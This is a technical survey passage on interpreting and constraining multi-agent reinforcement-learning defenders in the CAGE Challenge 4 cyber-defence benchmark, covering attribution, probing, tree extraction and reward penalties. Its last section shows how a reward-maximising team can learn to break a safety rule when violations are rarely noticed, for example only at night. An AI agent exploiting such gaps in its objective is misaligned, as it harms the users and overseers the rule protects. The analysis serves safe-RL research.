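Methods that rank inputs by their influence on an action are of limited help in interpreting trained policies. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) notes that these methods typically cover a single step and struggle with long-term patterns. Barez and colleagues describe a similar limitation in language models, where most methods for finding circuits explain one piece of output at a time.

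Memory may not always be worth the added difficulty of interpretation. Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, trained MAPPO, independent PPO and QMIX on CAGE Challenge 4 with and without recurrent layers. The recurrent versions did slightly worse, possibly because of how the researchers implemented them. This suggests that an engineer could use policies without memory on this benchmark and lose little performance. Amato's warning that memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse still applies to other problems.

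### What several agents add

When agents share one actor, the same weights have to produce several kinds of behaviour. In CAGE Challenge 4, each observation contains a nine-bit label for the agent's zone, so a shared actor can learn to respond to the same alerts differently in different zones. Checking its behaviour under one label therefore reveals little about its behaviour under another, and a hidden unit may serve a different function under each label.

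Separate actors avoid this, but they leave more parameters to interpret. With 92 inputs and 80 actions, each of the four smaller agents would need 15,312 parameters in the same two-layer design, and the whole team would have 94,642. Sharing an actor may also reduce the number of valid explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, that number fell as they went from one gate to four. However, their gates had separate outputs, whereas agents that share an actor use the same ones.

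Agents that train together can also develop conventions. Suppose defender A restores its server at the first alert, while B waits until its own alert has lasted ten steps. If a restoration always finishes within ten steps and both alerts start together, the two servers are never offline at the same time. To someone who reads only one of the policies, A looks hasty or B looks slow, and the reason for the delay is clear only when both are read together. If the engineer later retrains B to respond faster, A's unchanged policy becomes dangerous because both servers could then be offline at once.

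Such conventions are hard to find in logs. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) explain in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* that each agent's policy governs only its local behaviour, possibly without information about what the others do. This makes it hard to infer from raw records how the agents cooperated, or even the order in which the team completed its tasks. The number of possible action combinations adds to the difficulty. Rigoni and colleagues count more than 80 actions for each of four CAGE agents and more than 200 for the fifth. Using 80 and 200 as the counts, the agents have 520 individual actions in total, but $80^4 \times 200$, or about 8.2 billion, joint actions at a single step.

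Messages between agents can make a team easier or harder to interpret, depending on whether a person or the training process defines the code. CAGE agents can send each other eight bits at a time, and TTCP leaves the meaning of the bits to the user. Rigoni and colleagues defined the codes themselves, including one in which four bits counted infected processes and four counted suspicious events, so a person could read every message. If training produces the code instead, the meaning of a message depends on how the sender's network generates it and how the receiver's network responds. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect that decoding such messages may amount to looking for patterns, or for similarities between the agents' internal representations. Messages brought no significant benefit in Rigoni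 and colleagues' experiments, so a designer could keep them readable or drop them.

A shared reward makes it hard to tell which agent caused an outcome. In CAGE Challenge 4, the whole team receives a penalty when a user cannot work or an intruder does damage. During the first phase, a reward of −3 could mean that one user failed to reach a service in a restricted zone, that an intruder disrupted a host at headquarters, or that three users could not work on their own machines. Those machines may have been unavailable because an intruder had damaged them or because a blue agent was restoring them. *MACIE* (2025) observes that methods for splitting a reward into contributions from different features do not extend naturally to collective rewards. When a rule depends on several agents' actions, it is even harder to tell which agent is responsible for breaking it.

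Giving each agent its own reward would make the rewards easier to interpret. Rigoni and colleagues tried this with independent PPO, dividing the same total reward among the agents according to their own actions and zones. The agents learned markedly worse than with the shared reward, and a mixture of the two did not match the shared reward either. Rigoni and colleagues suggest that agents with few responsibilities received too little feedback to learn from.

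The researchers also tried to understand the trained policies by tabulating the action that blue agents chose most often at each stage of an intrusion. The agents tended to respond more strongly once an intruder had gained access to a host. But they often chose "Analyse", which only gathers information, even when the intruder had full control, and the researchers found no consistent correlation between the agents' reactions and the intruder's activity. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the agents were following a rule that the table didn't show or had not learned to respond well.

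### Whether the critic explains the policy

The critic's output also reveals little about why the actors behave as they do, even though the critic receives information about the whole team and is used in training to judge their actions. In Silva's version of MAPPO, the critic combines the observations of all five agents into 320 numbers and outputs a single number, the predicted return. A prediction of −10 might reflect a near-certain penalty of 10 or a one-in-ten chance of losing 100. The prediction does not distinguish these cases or identify the host or agent responsible.

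A MAPPO critic cannot compare two actions in the same situation, because it does not take the current actions as input. MADDPG's critic does take them, so it can make this comparison. For example, it might predict a return of −40 if A restores and −55 if A waits, with B's action held fixed. The engineer can see from this that the predicted return is 15 points higher for restoring, but not why. To find out, the engineer would have to interpret the critic, which is a larger network than the actor. For the CAGE team, the critic would take 578 observation entries and 520 possible actions as input, and with the same two hidden layers it would have 74,561 parameters.

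The prediction may also be wrong. Training reduces the critic's average error over the steps the team has recorded. If both servers have almost never raised an alert at the same time, that situation hardly affects the average, and the critic's value for it is mostly a guess based on other situations. The engineer is most likely to want help with such rare cases. Even a good estimate holds only if the agents keep following their current policies, so a low value may mean either that the situation is bad or that the team handles it badly.

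The actor's choices also need not match the critic's estimates. A MAPPO actor's probabilities result from many past updates, which used earlier versions of the critic and the rewards that followed the actor's actions. If the actor restores with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4, and the random draw selects "wait", there is no further reason for that choice. An engineer can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable action.

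### The update rule and the kind of policy

How hard a policy is to interpret depends on the kind of function the designer chose to train, not on the use of MADDPG or MAPPO. Either algorithm can also train a rule as simple as defender A's, which has two parameters. An actor with 33,394 parameters would be just as hard to interpret if independent PPO had trained it, or if it had learned to imitate a human operator.

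Decision trees are the usual alternative, and *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports recent work that makes on-policy learning of trees possible. It also warns that a tree with too many nodes may be no more interpretable than a large network. A full tree fifteen yes-or-no questions deep has 32,768 endpoints, nearly as many as the illustrative actor has parameters. A person could still explain a past action by following its fifteen questions, but working out everything the tree might do in future would be harder. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes learning an interpretable policy directly from fitting an interpretable model to an existing policy, and the result has to be small either way.

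Computation spread over many weights is a general problem of deep learning, found in image classifiers too. Memory also makes a recurrent network hard to interpret when it controls a single robot. Conventions and shared rewards come from having a team, with or without neural networks. If the engineer replaced A's and B's networks with two small decision trees, each tree would be easy to read, but the reason for B's ten-step delay would still lie in A's tree, and the log would still show only one reward for both agents.

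## Methods that explain or replace a neural policy

An engineer who wants to understand a trained MADDPG or MAPPO team can keep its networks and explain them, or replace them with policies a person can read. Poupart and colleagues argue for keeping the networks and using "direct interpretability", their term for post-hoc methods that work on a trained network without altering its design or extracting a simpler model from it. These methods leave the team's performance unchanged. In their view, policies that are readable by design scale poorly to complex tasks and large teams, and often perform worse.

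Poupart and colleagues group the uses of these methods by whether the engineer wants to study a single agent, a team or the training process. In a single agent, the engineer might look for a bias picked up in training or edit out a dangerous behaviour. In a team, the engineer might measure each agent's contribution, find agents with similar roles or decode a learned message. In the training process, the engineer could track when a skill appears or disappears. Much of this is proposed work without results so far, and Poupart and colleagues call the directions speculative. Most of the methods come from work on image classifiers and language models.

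### Attributing an action to its inputs

Input attribution gives each input a number for its influence on an action. For example, defender A might have two sensors on its server, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal to 1 for an alert and 0 otherwise. A small network computes the score for restoring as

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

The score is 0 without an alert and 1 with one alert or two, and A restores when it is 1.

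Gradient methods use the slope of the score with respect to each input. Perturbation methods switch an input off and record how much the score changes. When both sensors raise an alert, either alert alone is enough, so both methods give each alert an attribution of zero. An engineer could wrongly conclude that the alerts had nothing to do with the restoration.

The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging each input's effect on the score over every order in which the inputs could be switched on. Switching on $x_1$ first raises the score by 1, and switching it on second adds nothing, so its attribution is 0.5. The same is true of $x_2$. This seems more sensible, but it depends on what "off" means, which is less obvious for an input such as the mission phase. The fifth CAGE agent's 209 bits also have far too many orders to try, so a program has to estimate the values from a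 sample.

These methods measure different things, so their results differ even though each is calculated correctly. An engineer who confuses one measurement with another will misunderstand the policy. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the network produced the action, and plausible if it matches what a person expects. People expect a defender to respond to alerts, so a chart with alerts at the top looks convincing whether or not it is faithful.

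Faithfulness is hard to measure because there are no ground-truth explanations to compare with, as Poupart and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that post-hoc methods often produce metrics with little predictive power. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of these methods approximate the network near one input, and that the errors can compound into an incorrect explanation. The engineer can at least test an explanation's predictions. If an attribution identifies one alert as decisive, removing that alert should change the action, and removing alerts with low scores should not.

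Even a faithful attribution leaves out much of the policy's rule. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) object in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* that importance scores highlight parts of the input without showing how the policy uses them. For example, an attribution of 0.5 for each of A's two alerts does not show whether A needs both or only one.

### Probing the activations

A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a hidden layer contains information about something, such as whether an intruder controls a server. The engineer runs the team in a simulator, records the layer's activations $h$ at each step together with the true answer, and fits

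$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

If the probe $p$ predicts the answer well in new runs, the layer contains the information. Poupart and colleagues report that simple probes gave valuable insights into AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games. They suggest probing each agent during training to track which concepts it learns.

A successful probe may still reveal little about the policy. If an alert alone identifies an intruder 90% of the time, a probe with 90% accuracy may only be recovering the alert. The engineer can check this by fitting the same probe to the raw observations. The actor's activations may also encode information that doesn't affect its actions. To test this, the engineer can shift the activations in the direction $w$ and see whether the action changes.

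Activation steering relies on the same kind of intervention. Poupart and colleagues cite work in which steering made an agent favour different goals, and suggest using it to make agents more cooperative. A change in the action shows that the direction can affect behaviour, but not that it does so in normal operation, because a strong push may create activations that never normally occur.

### The dispute over attention weights

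Some networks contain an attention mechanism, which combines several vectors into a weighted sum and computes new weights for each input. The weights usually add up to 1. Researchers disagree about whether the weights explain a network's decision, for example whether a weight of 0.8 on the vector describing teammate B means that B had the most influence.

As explanations, attention weights have the advantage of being part of the computation that produced the action, unlike an approximation fitted afterwards. A weight of zero removes a vector from the sum. However, a weight measures how much of a vector enters the sum, not its effect on the result. Suppose one vector has a weight of 0.9 and would raise the score for restoring by 0.1 at full weight, while another has a weight of 0.1 and would raise it by 5. They contribute 0.09 and 0.5, so the vector with the smaller weight has more than five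 times the effect. Earlier layers may also have mixed information between the vectors, in which case the weight on B's vector is not a weight on B's observation.

In one StarCraft battle played by their system, ELV, Sun and colleagues measured how much agent 1 "depends" on each of its two teammates. The figures were 0.502 and 0.498 at the start. The figure for agent 3 rose to 0.541 when agent 3 chased an enemy and agent 1 supported it from a distance. Sun and colleagues interpret this rise as a sign of coordinated tactics. However, the rise is small, and they calculate the figure from the network's interaction scores for analysis, so the network itself does not apply it as a weight. Only an intervention, such as changing those scores and rerunning the agent, could show whether agent 1 would have acted differently.

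### Explaining what a team did

Shapley values can also measure how much each agent contributes. Let $v(C)$ be the average return when only the agents in group $C$ use their trained policies and the others follow a fixed substitute, such as always waiting. With $n$ agents, agent $i$'s contribution is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big],$$

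where $N$ is the whole team. Suppose the return is 0 with neither trained policy, 30 with A's alone, 20 with B's alone and 40 with both. A adds 30 if it joins first and 20 if it joins second, so its contribution is 25, and B's is 15. The method needs test runs for every group, which means 32 groups for five agents and 1,024 for ten. Poupart and colleagues note the expense. The result is also an average over many runs, so it does not show who caused a particular outage, and it would change if the substitute policy restored instead of waiting.

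Boggess and colleagues explain the order of events. Their method extracts the tasks each agent completed in a run and draws a diagram with one node per task, labelled with the agents that did it. Arrows show which tasks came before others. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown, which happens often because each agent records only its own part of the run. The method uses a set of these diagrams to answer questions about when agents do a task, why they do not do it and what they do next. Its answers use "must" for conditions it can establish and "may" for those whose timing is uncertain.

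Boggess and colleagues tested the method with up to nine agents and 19 tasks. In two user studies, the summaries and explanations significantly improved participants' answers to questions about the agents and their ratings of their own understanding. These results are stronger evidence of usefulness than a plausible-looking chart. They also prove that a diagram is correct and complete, but only for a single run. To describe future behaviour, they suggest simulating many runs and reporting a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. That diagram will not show a rare failure, such as defenders A and B taking both servers down in one run out of a thousand.

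### Extracting a decision tree

Replacing the network with a tree avoids the problem of faithfulness, because the tree is then the policy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced the method on which most later work builds. Their algorithm, VIPER, treats the trained network as a teacher and repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy, which is the teacher in the first round and the latest tree after that.
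2. Label every state visited with the action the teacher would take there.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training sample that favours states where a mistake would be costly.
5. Fit a decision tree to the sample.

After the last round, VIPER selects the tree that does best in further tests.

Running the tree during training is important because its mistakes lead to states that the teacher would never reach. A tree trained only on the teacher's own runs has no examples of how to recover from those states. Chen and colleagues tested trees trained this way on a navigation task scored by a penalty, where lower is better. Their penalty was 221.19, compared with 122.67 for the teacher and about 144 for the best extraction methods.

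VIPER measures the cost of a mistake as

$$\ell(s)=V^{*}(s)-\min_a Q^{*}(s,a),$$

the difference between the teacher's expected return and the return after the worst possible action. If restoring leads to −40 and waiting to −55, the weight is 15. In a quiet state where the values are −20 and −20.5, it is 0.5, so the sample will include the first state thirty times as often.

Without such weights, a tree can agree with its teacher on almost every step and still fail. Bastani and colleagues construct a $T$-step task in which the teacher earns a reward of $T$. One policy earns nothing even though the share of steps on which it disagrees with the teacher shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, while another disagrees on a constant share of steps and loses less than one unit of reward. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a tree is a good replacement for its teacher, or even a good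 explanation of it, because the few disagreements may occur at the steps that determine the reward.

Bastani and colleagues prove a limit on the reward lost by a general version of their method, but the proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have. VIPER is therefore a heuristic. In their experiments, its trees achieved perfect scores with fewer than 1,000 nodes on cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and on a version of the video game Pong that uses positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels.

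The weights are easier to compute for MADDPG than for MAPPO because only MADDPG's critic rates actions, as VIPER requires. For teachers without such a critic, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the actor's probability for an action as that action's value. If a MAPPO actor restores with probability 0.99 and waits with probability 0.01, the weight is about 4.6. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 0.4. This weight measures how strongly the actor prefers an action, which may differ from how much the team would lose by choosing the other one.

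### Why separately fitted trees can fail together

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang et al., 2022) extended VIPER to teams. Its simpler algorithm, IVIPER, fits a tree for one agent while all the others keep their neural policies, then does the same for the next agent. Each tree therefore learns to work with neural teammates, even though trees will eventually replace them too.

This can break a convention such as the one in which A restores at once and B waits ten steps. If a restoration takes a server offline for nine steps and both servers start raising alerts at step 0, the neural A's server is offline from step 0 to step 8, and the neural B restores at step 10. Suppose the tree for A simplifies the rule slightly and restores at step 1, and the tree for B restores at step 9. Each tree works with the other agent's neural policy, because A's tree has its server back by step 10 and the neural A has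 its server back by step 9. When both trees run together, both servers are offline at step 9.

MAVIPER addresses this by training all the trees at once. It collects examples from runs in which every agent already uses its latest tree. To estimate how much harm an agent's mistake does, it averages over the actions the teammates might take instead of assuming that they act like the teacher. It then grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a split to one tree, it predicts what the other trees will do once they are finished, and discards examples in which too many of them are likely to choose the wrong action. A small tree has only a few splits, and this reserves them for situations in which the rest of the team is also likely to act correctly.

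Milani and colleagues used MADDPG teachers and limited the trees to a depth of six questions. When a single agent used a MAVIPER tree of that depth among neural teammates, the team kept more than 75% of the teacher's performance in all three test environments. The differences were larger when whole teams used trees. In one task, two defenders must cover two targets at once so that an adversary can't tell which is real. With trees of depth four, MAVIPER defenders succeeded in 76–79% of episodes, depending on the adversary, compared with 32–34% for IVIPER and 79–93% for MADDPG.

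The trees show why. Each MAVIPER defender most often based its decisions on the position of a different target, whereas both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real target. The loss of performance was greater in another task, where predators chase prey. MAVIPER predators touched MADDPG prey 1.37 times per episode, compared with 2.54 for MADDPG predators. Milani and colleagues suspect that a small tree cannot easily capture the right behaviour when an agent has 22 or 24 inputs.

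### Smaller costs and larger teams

HYDRAVIPER, an algorithm by Chen and colleagues, extracts trees much faster than MAVIPER, taking 206 seconds on the navigation task compared with almost six hours. It averages the teammates' critic values to choose the same critical states for the whole team, then fits each agent's tree separately. This suggests that trees can coordinate without being grown jointly, as long as they are trained on shared examples and on runs in which their teammates are also trees. HYDRAVIPER also uses fewer simulated runs on clearly poor candidates.

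The table gives their main results for trees of depth four. The teacher was MADDPG in the first two tasks and MPLight, a method for traffic signals, in the other two.

| Task | Measure | Neural teacher | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 agents | Penalty (lower is better) | 122.67 | 160.87 | 144.35 | 144.48 |
| Hiding the real target, 2 defenders | Reward (higher is better) | 8.19 | 6.94 | 7.74 | 7.72 |
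| Cologne traffic, 3 junctions | Queue length (lower is better) | 18.94 | 22.06 | 25.85 | 16.72 |
| Ingolstadt traffic, 7 junctions | Queue length (lower is better) | 23.01 | 21.51 | 24.26 | 19.77 |

HYDRAVIPER's penalty on the navigation task was 18% higher than the teacher's. At Ingolstadt, however, its queues were 14% shorter, a difference larger than the margin of error. Trees can outperform their teacher because the last step of the algorithm selects them by measured results rather than by similarity to the teacher. The effect of readability on performance therefore varies by task, and in some tasks a few simple questions may be enough for a good policy. A depth of four was best in all four tasks, perhaps because deeper trees needed more data.

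These results weaken Poupart and colleagues' objection that extraction requires too many resources, but not their doubts about scale. To Chen and colleagues' knowledge, seven agents was the largest coordinated team to which anyone had applied interpretable multi-agent learning. To weight an example, HYDRAVIPER has to find the team's worst joint action, and the seven junctions have 1,944 possible joint actions. Dividing the junctions into two groups reduced this to 72 for the larger group and maintained performance. The five CAGE agents have more than 8 billion joint actions, so an engineer would have to divide them too, but even a pair of the agents with fewer actions has 6,400.

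Neither Milani and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested whether people understood the trees. Chen and colleagues call their evaluation "functionally grounded", meaning that it measures performance and the amount of computation instead of testing the trees with users. The main evidence that these trees are readable is their small size.

### Concepts, programs and logical rules

A concept bottleneck can also make a policy readable. It makes the network first compute a small set of meaningful quantities, such as whether an intruder is present, and base its decision only on those. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains such concepts with supervision and lets a user change one at run time to see how the team's cooperation changes. The paper claims to overcome the usual trade-off between performance and interpretability.

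Sun and colleagues make a similar claim for ELV, which replaces the agents' scoring networks in QMIX with a concept bottleneck. It outperformed QMIX on foraging and StarCraft tasks, and won over 90% of its battles on one very hard StarCraft map. Performance on that map dropped sharply when the number of concepts was reduced to eight. Using 24 concepts gave more reliable results on complex maps, but more concepts are harder to read.

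ELV's concepts also have no names. Each is a vector that the network learns, and the researchers work out its meaning afterwards by gradient attribution, which brings back the problem of faithfulness. Even named concepts can mislead if the network uses small variations in them to pass on other information, which is called concept leakage. According to its equations, ELV computes a shared context from all the agents' concepts during both training and operation, so network defenders would apparently need a reliable channel between them to use ELV.

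Other researchers have large language models write policies as computer programs. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the language model receives the other agent's source code, writes the best response it can, and revises it using results from running the code. Like MAVIPER, this lets one agent's policy take account of the readable policy its partner will use. The tests covered simple coordination games and a foraging task.

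*RELIC* (2026) presents complete programs for teams with three roles, so a reader can check whether the roles differ or are copies of one general rule. It also warns that the programs contain redundant branches and that plausible-looking code is not evidence of usefulness. A program that runs the system accurately describes how the system works, but a reader can still misjudge which parts of it affect the result. Deleting a branch and repeating the tests would show whether that branch matters.

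*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) proves, for one family of job-scheduling programs, that larger programs can represent better policies. But its experiments limit the depth to four, because people find large programs hard to understand. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) extracts logical rules from a trained actor. For a defender, a rule might be "restore if both sensors raise an alert, or if one does and the other server is up". The extracted rules match the actor closely but not exactly, so an engineer who installs them has to repeat the tests. The model trains with an ordinary critic, which suggests that MAPPO could train it too, but this would still have to be shown for a team.

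Some methods add a written explanation. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) first extracts a tree that imitates the agent, then has a language model describe the behaviour in words. If the network still selects the actions, the explanation can be wrong because the tree departs from the network or because the text departs from the tree.

### What an engineer can check

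A tree of depth four has at most 16 endpoints, so an engineer can list everything it will do, even in unseen cases, which no attribution or probe allows. Larger trees lose this advantage, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot work through deep VIPER trees in their heads. Some of that size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. However, *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the extracted policy performs poorly when no small tree fits the teacher well.

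These methods would be hard to apply to network defence. The fifth CAGE agent has up to 242 actions, and a tree with 16 leaves could choose at most 16 of them. To make every action available, the tree would need a depth of at least eight. The engineer could instead let the tree choose only the type of action and use a fixed rule to choose the host. MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER trees also respond only to the latest observation. If a recurrent teacher acts on an alert from 28 steps ago, the tree can match it only if someone adds a suitable input, such as the time since the last alert.

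Attribution and probing are useful for investigating a past action when no readable policy performs well enough, provided the engineer treats the result as a hypothesis and tests it. If a rule has to hold in every case, a small decision tree is a better starting point, even if it achieves less reward.

But a readable policy can still break a rule. If defenders A and B each have a tree with 16 endpoints, there are at most 256 pairs of endpoints, and an engineer can easily find those in which both defenders restore a server. The engineer also needs a model of the network to determine whether the two alert patterns behind such a pair can occur together, and whether one server will still be offline when the other restoration begins.

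Bastani and colleagues had such a model for a simplified Pong game, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. Their tree achieved a perfect score, but when they formally checked it together with the game's physics, they found a starting position from which it would miss the ball. They fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer, without changing the policy.

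## Why maximising reward does not guarantee a constraint

With MADDPG and MAPPO, the risk of a broken rule starts in the objective. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$, $\Pi$ the set of all available policies and $\Pi_C$ the subset that satisfies the constraint. Gu and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as

$$\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_C} J(\pi).$$

MADDPG and MAPPO instead search all of $\Pi$ for the policy with the highest return. That policy solves the constrained problem only if it happens to satisfy the constraint.

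### A policy that breaks the rule can rank first

Suppose intruders control both servers in the two-server example. If A and B restore both servers at once instead of one after the other, they remove the intruders sooner and gain 10 points, but they also take the service down. The designer therefore adds a penalty $P$, which the simulator charges only when a user notices the outage. If a user notices 20% of the time, restoring both servers at once changes the expected return by

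$$10 - 0.2P.$$

With a penalty of 40, breaking the rule still raises the return by 2. A policy that breaks the rule at every opportunity therefore scores higher than one that never does, and an algorithm that finds it has correctly solved the problem it was given. The penalty must exceed 50 to deter the violation.

Even that may not be enough, because 20% is an average. Suppose users notice 38% of outages during the day and 2% at night. A penalty of 60 then reduces the reward by an average of 22.8 points during the day but only 1.2 at night, so the best policy restores both servers together at night. The penalty must exceed 500 to prevent this. Delayed complaints also raise the required penalty, because future rewards are discounted. If the complaint arrives 100 steps after the restoration, the original threshold of 50 rises to 137 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and to about 8,400 with $\gamma = 0.95$.

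A simulator can detect when both servers are offline, so the designer could penalise the outage itself instead of the complaint. Any penalty above 10 would then be enough in this example. This is a clear improvement, but the designer still has to know the most a team could gain by breaking the rule in any situation.

### When a larger penalty works

The designer could also choose an enormous penalty to be on the safe side. In theory, this works under three conditions: the problem is finite, at least one policy is safe, and the algorithm finds the exact optimum. A finite problem has a finite number of deterministic joint policies. If every violation might incur the penalty, there is a smallest probability $\varepsilon$ with which a rule-breaking policy incurs it. Let $J_{\text{safe}}$ be the return of the best safe policy and $J_{\max}$ the highest return any policy can earn before penalties.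 Ignoring discounting, every rule-breaking policy ranks below the best safe one if

$$P > \frac{J_{\max} - J_{\text{safe}}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a similar result for deterministic systems without a time limit. They assume that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within $T_f$ steps. Every optimal policy is then safe and achieves the same return as the best safe policy, provided the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. Their formula for a sufficient penalty contains the factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$, so the penalty can grow exponentially with the delay before failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) obtains a related guarantee by making unsafe states permanent and applying a penalty at every step spent in them.

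The penalty needed to prevent failure also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for reaching a stable orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded it for being near the right height, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be 111 times the reward for a step, because the satellite could collect reward on its way to failure. *ROSARL* (2023) estimates, during training, a penalty meant to minimise the probability of reaching unsafe states whatever the task reward. If chance events can cause a failure under every policy, that minimum is still above zero.

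The shape of the penalty also matters. *CSPO* (2026) points out that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess cost, usually enforce a limit exactly only as their coefficient goes to infinity. For example, if each unit of excess downtime $x$ adds 10 points of reward and the penalty is $\rho x^2$, the best policy has an excess of $5/\rho$, which shrinks as $\rho$ grows but never reaches zero.

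Penalties are also poorly suited to limits that allow some risk. Suppose a defender may cause an outage with a probability of at most 1% and has three options: wait, with no risk and no gain; make a small repair, with a 1% risk and a gain of 4 points; or make a large repair, with a 2% risk and a gain of 10. The small repair is the best single option within the limit. However, it beats waiting only if the penalty is below 400 and beats the large repair only if the penalty is above 600, so no penalty makes it the highest-scoring option. *Vulcan* (2018) gives a similar example.

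Randomised policies do not solve this. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, the best policy within the limit takes a risky action 10% of the time. Only one penalty makes this policy optimal, and at that penalty, taking the risky action every time is equally good. A larger penalty can still enforce a chance constraint, but it makes the policy more cautious. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) derives a sufficient penalty that is inversely proportional to the permitted probability, so a limit ten times stricter raises that penalty tenfold.

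### What large penalties do to training

These results describe exact optima, whereas MADDPG and MAPPO follow estimated gradients and may stop elsewhere. With a penalty of 100 that users trigger 20% of the time, restoring both servers at once loses a net 10 points on average. A policy that does this in one run out of a hundred has an average return only 0.1 points lower than one that never does, a difference few engineers would notice in a training curve.

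A larger penalty widens the difference in average return between safe and unsafe policies, but makes that difference harder to measure. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) analyses a task in which an accident has probability $p$ and gives a return of $-r$, while all other returns lie between −1 and 1. To deter accidents, $r$ must be much larger than $1/p$, and the variance of the return is then approximately $pr^2$. If an accident happens once in 1,000 runs and gives a return of −10,000, the variance is about 100,000, compared with at most 1 without accidents. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.1 then takes about 10 million runs, compared with at most 100 without accidents.

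MAPPO's critic provides a baseline for judging outcomes, which normally reduces this noise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a baseline does not solve the problem here, because it becomes just as hard to estimate. Normalising the returns does not restore the lost signal either. Their standard deviation in this example is about 316, so after normalisation all the returns without an accident lie within about 0.006 of each other, and the critic has to learn the difference between good and bad work from variations of that size.

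MADDPG can reuse a rare accident stored in its replay buffer, but it seldom samples one. If one run in 1,000 contains an accident, each run lasts 500 steps and the penalty falls on a single step, a buffer of a million steps contains about two penalised steps. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) trained MADDPG with batches of 1,024 steps, each of which would have about a 0.2% chance of including either penalised step. Most updates would therefore contain no information about the penalty, and an occasional update would contain a very large error.

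Large penalties can also teach a team to do nothing. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tested fixed penalties on Ant-Circle, a task for a simulated four-legged robot. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the policies earned high rewards but massively violated the constraint. With a coefficient of 5, they kept constraint costs low but never learned to earn any reward. Results vary by task. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found useful policies that satisfied their constraints and outperformed the method from *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Some methods, including the one in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), adjust the coefficient during training so that the designer doesn't have to search for a good value.

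With a team, inaction can result even when the algorithm finds the best policy available to it. Suppose again that A and B share an actor and receive identical alerts, so each restores with the same probability $q$. Take the outcome in which exactly one of them restores as the zero point. If both restore, the team gains 10 points and loses $0.2P$ on average, and if neither does, it loses 8. The expected score is

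$$q^2(10 - 0.2P) - 8(1-q)^2,$$

which, for penalties above 50, is highest when $q = 8/(0.2P - 2)$. The table shows the result for several penalties.

| Penalty | Chance that each defender restores | Both restore, so the service goes down | Neither restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 64% | 4% |
| 100 | 44% | 20% | 31% |
| 500 | 8.2% | 0.67% | 84% |
| 2,000 | 2.0% | 0.04% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.0016% | 99.2% |

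With a penalty of 60, which is above the threshold of 50, the service still goes down 64% of the time. With a penalty of 10,000, the defenders almost never cause an outage, but they leave the intruders in place 99.2% of the time. No finite penalty reduces the chance of an outage to zero. The earlier argument about finite problems does not apply because this shared actor cannot represent the policy "A restores and B waits". Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty makes optimal policies safe when the policies have a restricted form, such as a neural network. This example shows that a finite penalty can fail to do so for a team. Giving the actor a label that distinguishes A from B would fix this case.

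### Violations during and after training

A penalty affects learning only after the team has incurred it. MAPPO's random sampling and MADDPG's added noise therefore produce violations during training, and the policy improves partly by learning from them. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) notes that, with fixed penalties, much of the exploration takes place where the constraint is violated. These violations are harmless in a simulator but not on a live network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if an accident has probability $p$ per run, a learner needs about $1/p$ runs on average to experience one, or a billion runs for a one-in-a-billion accident. They conclude that hard constraints belong outside the learned part of the system.

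A trained MAPPO actor can also break a rule by chance. For discrete actions, the actor usually computes a score $z_k$ for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

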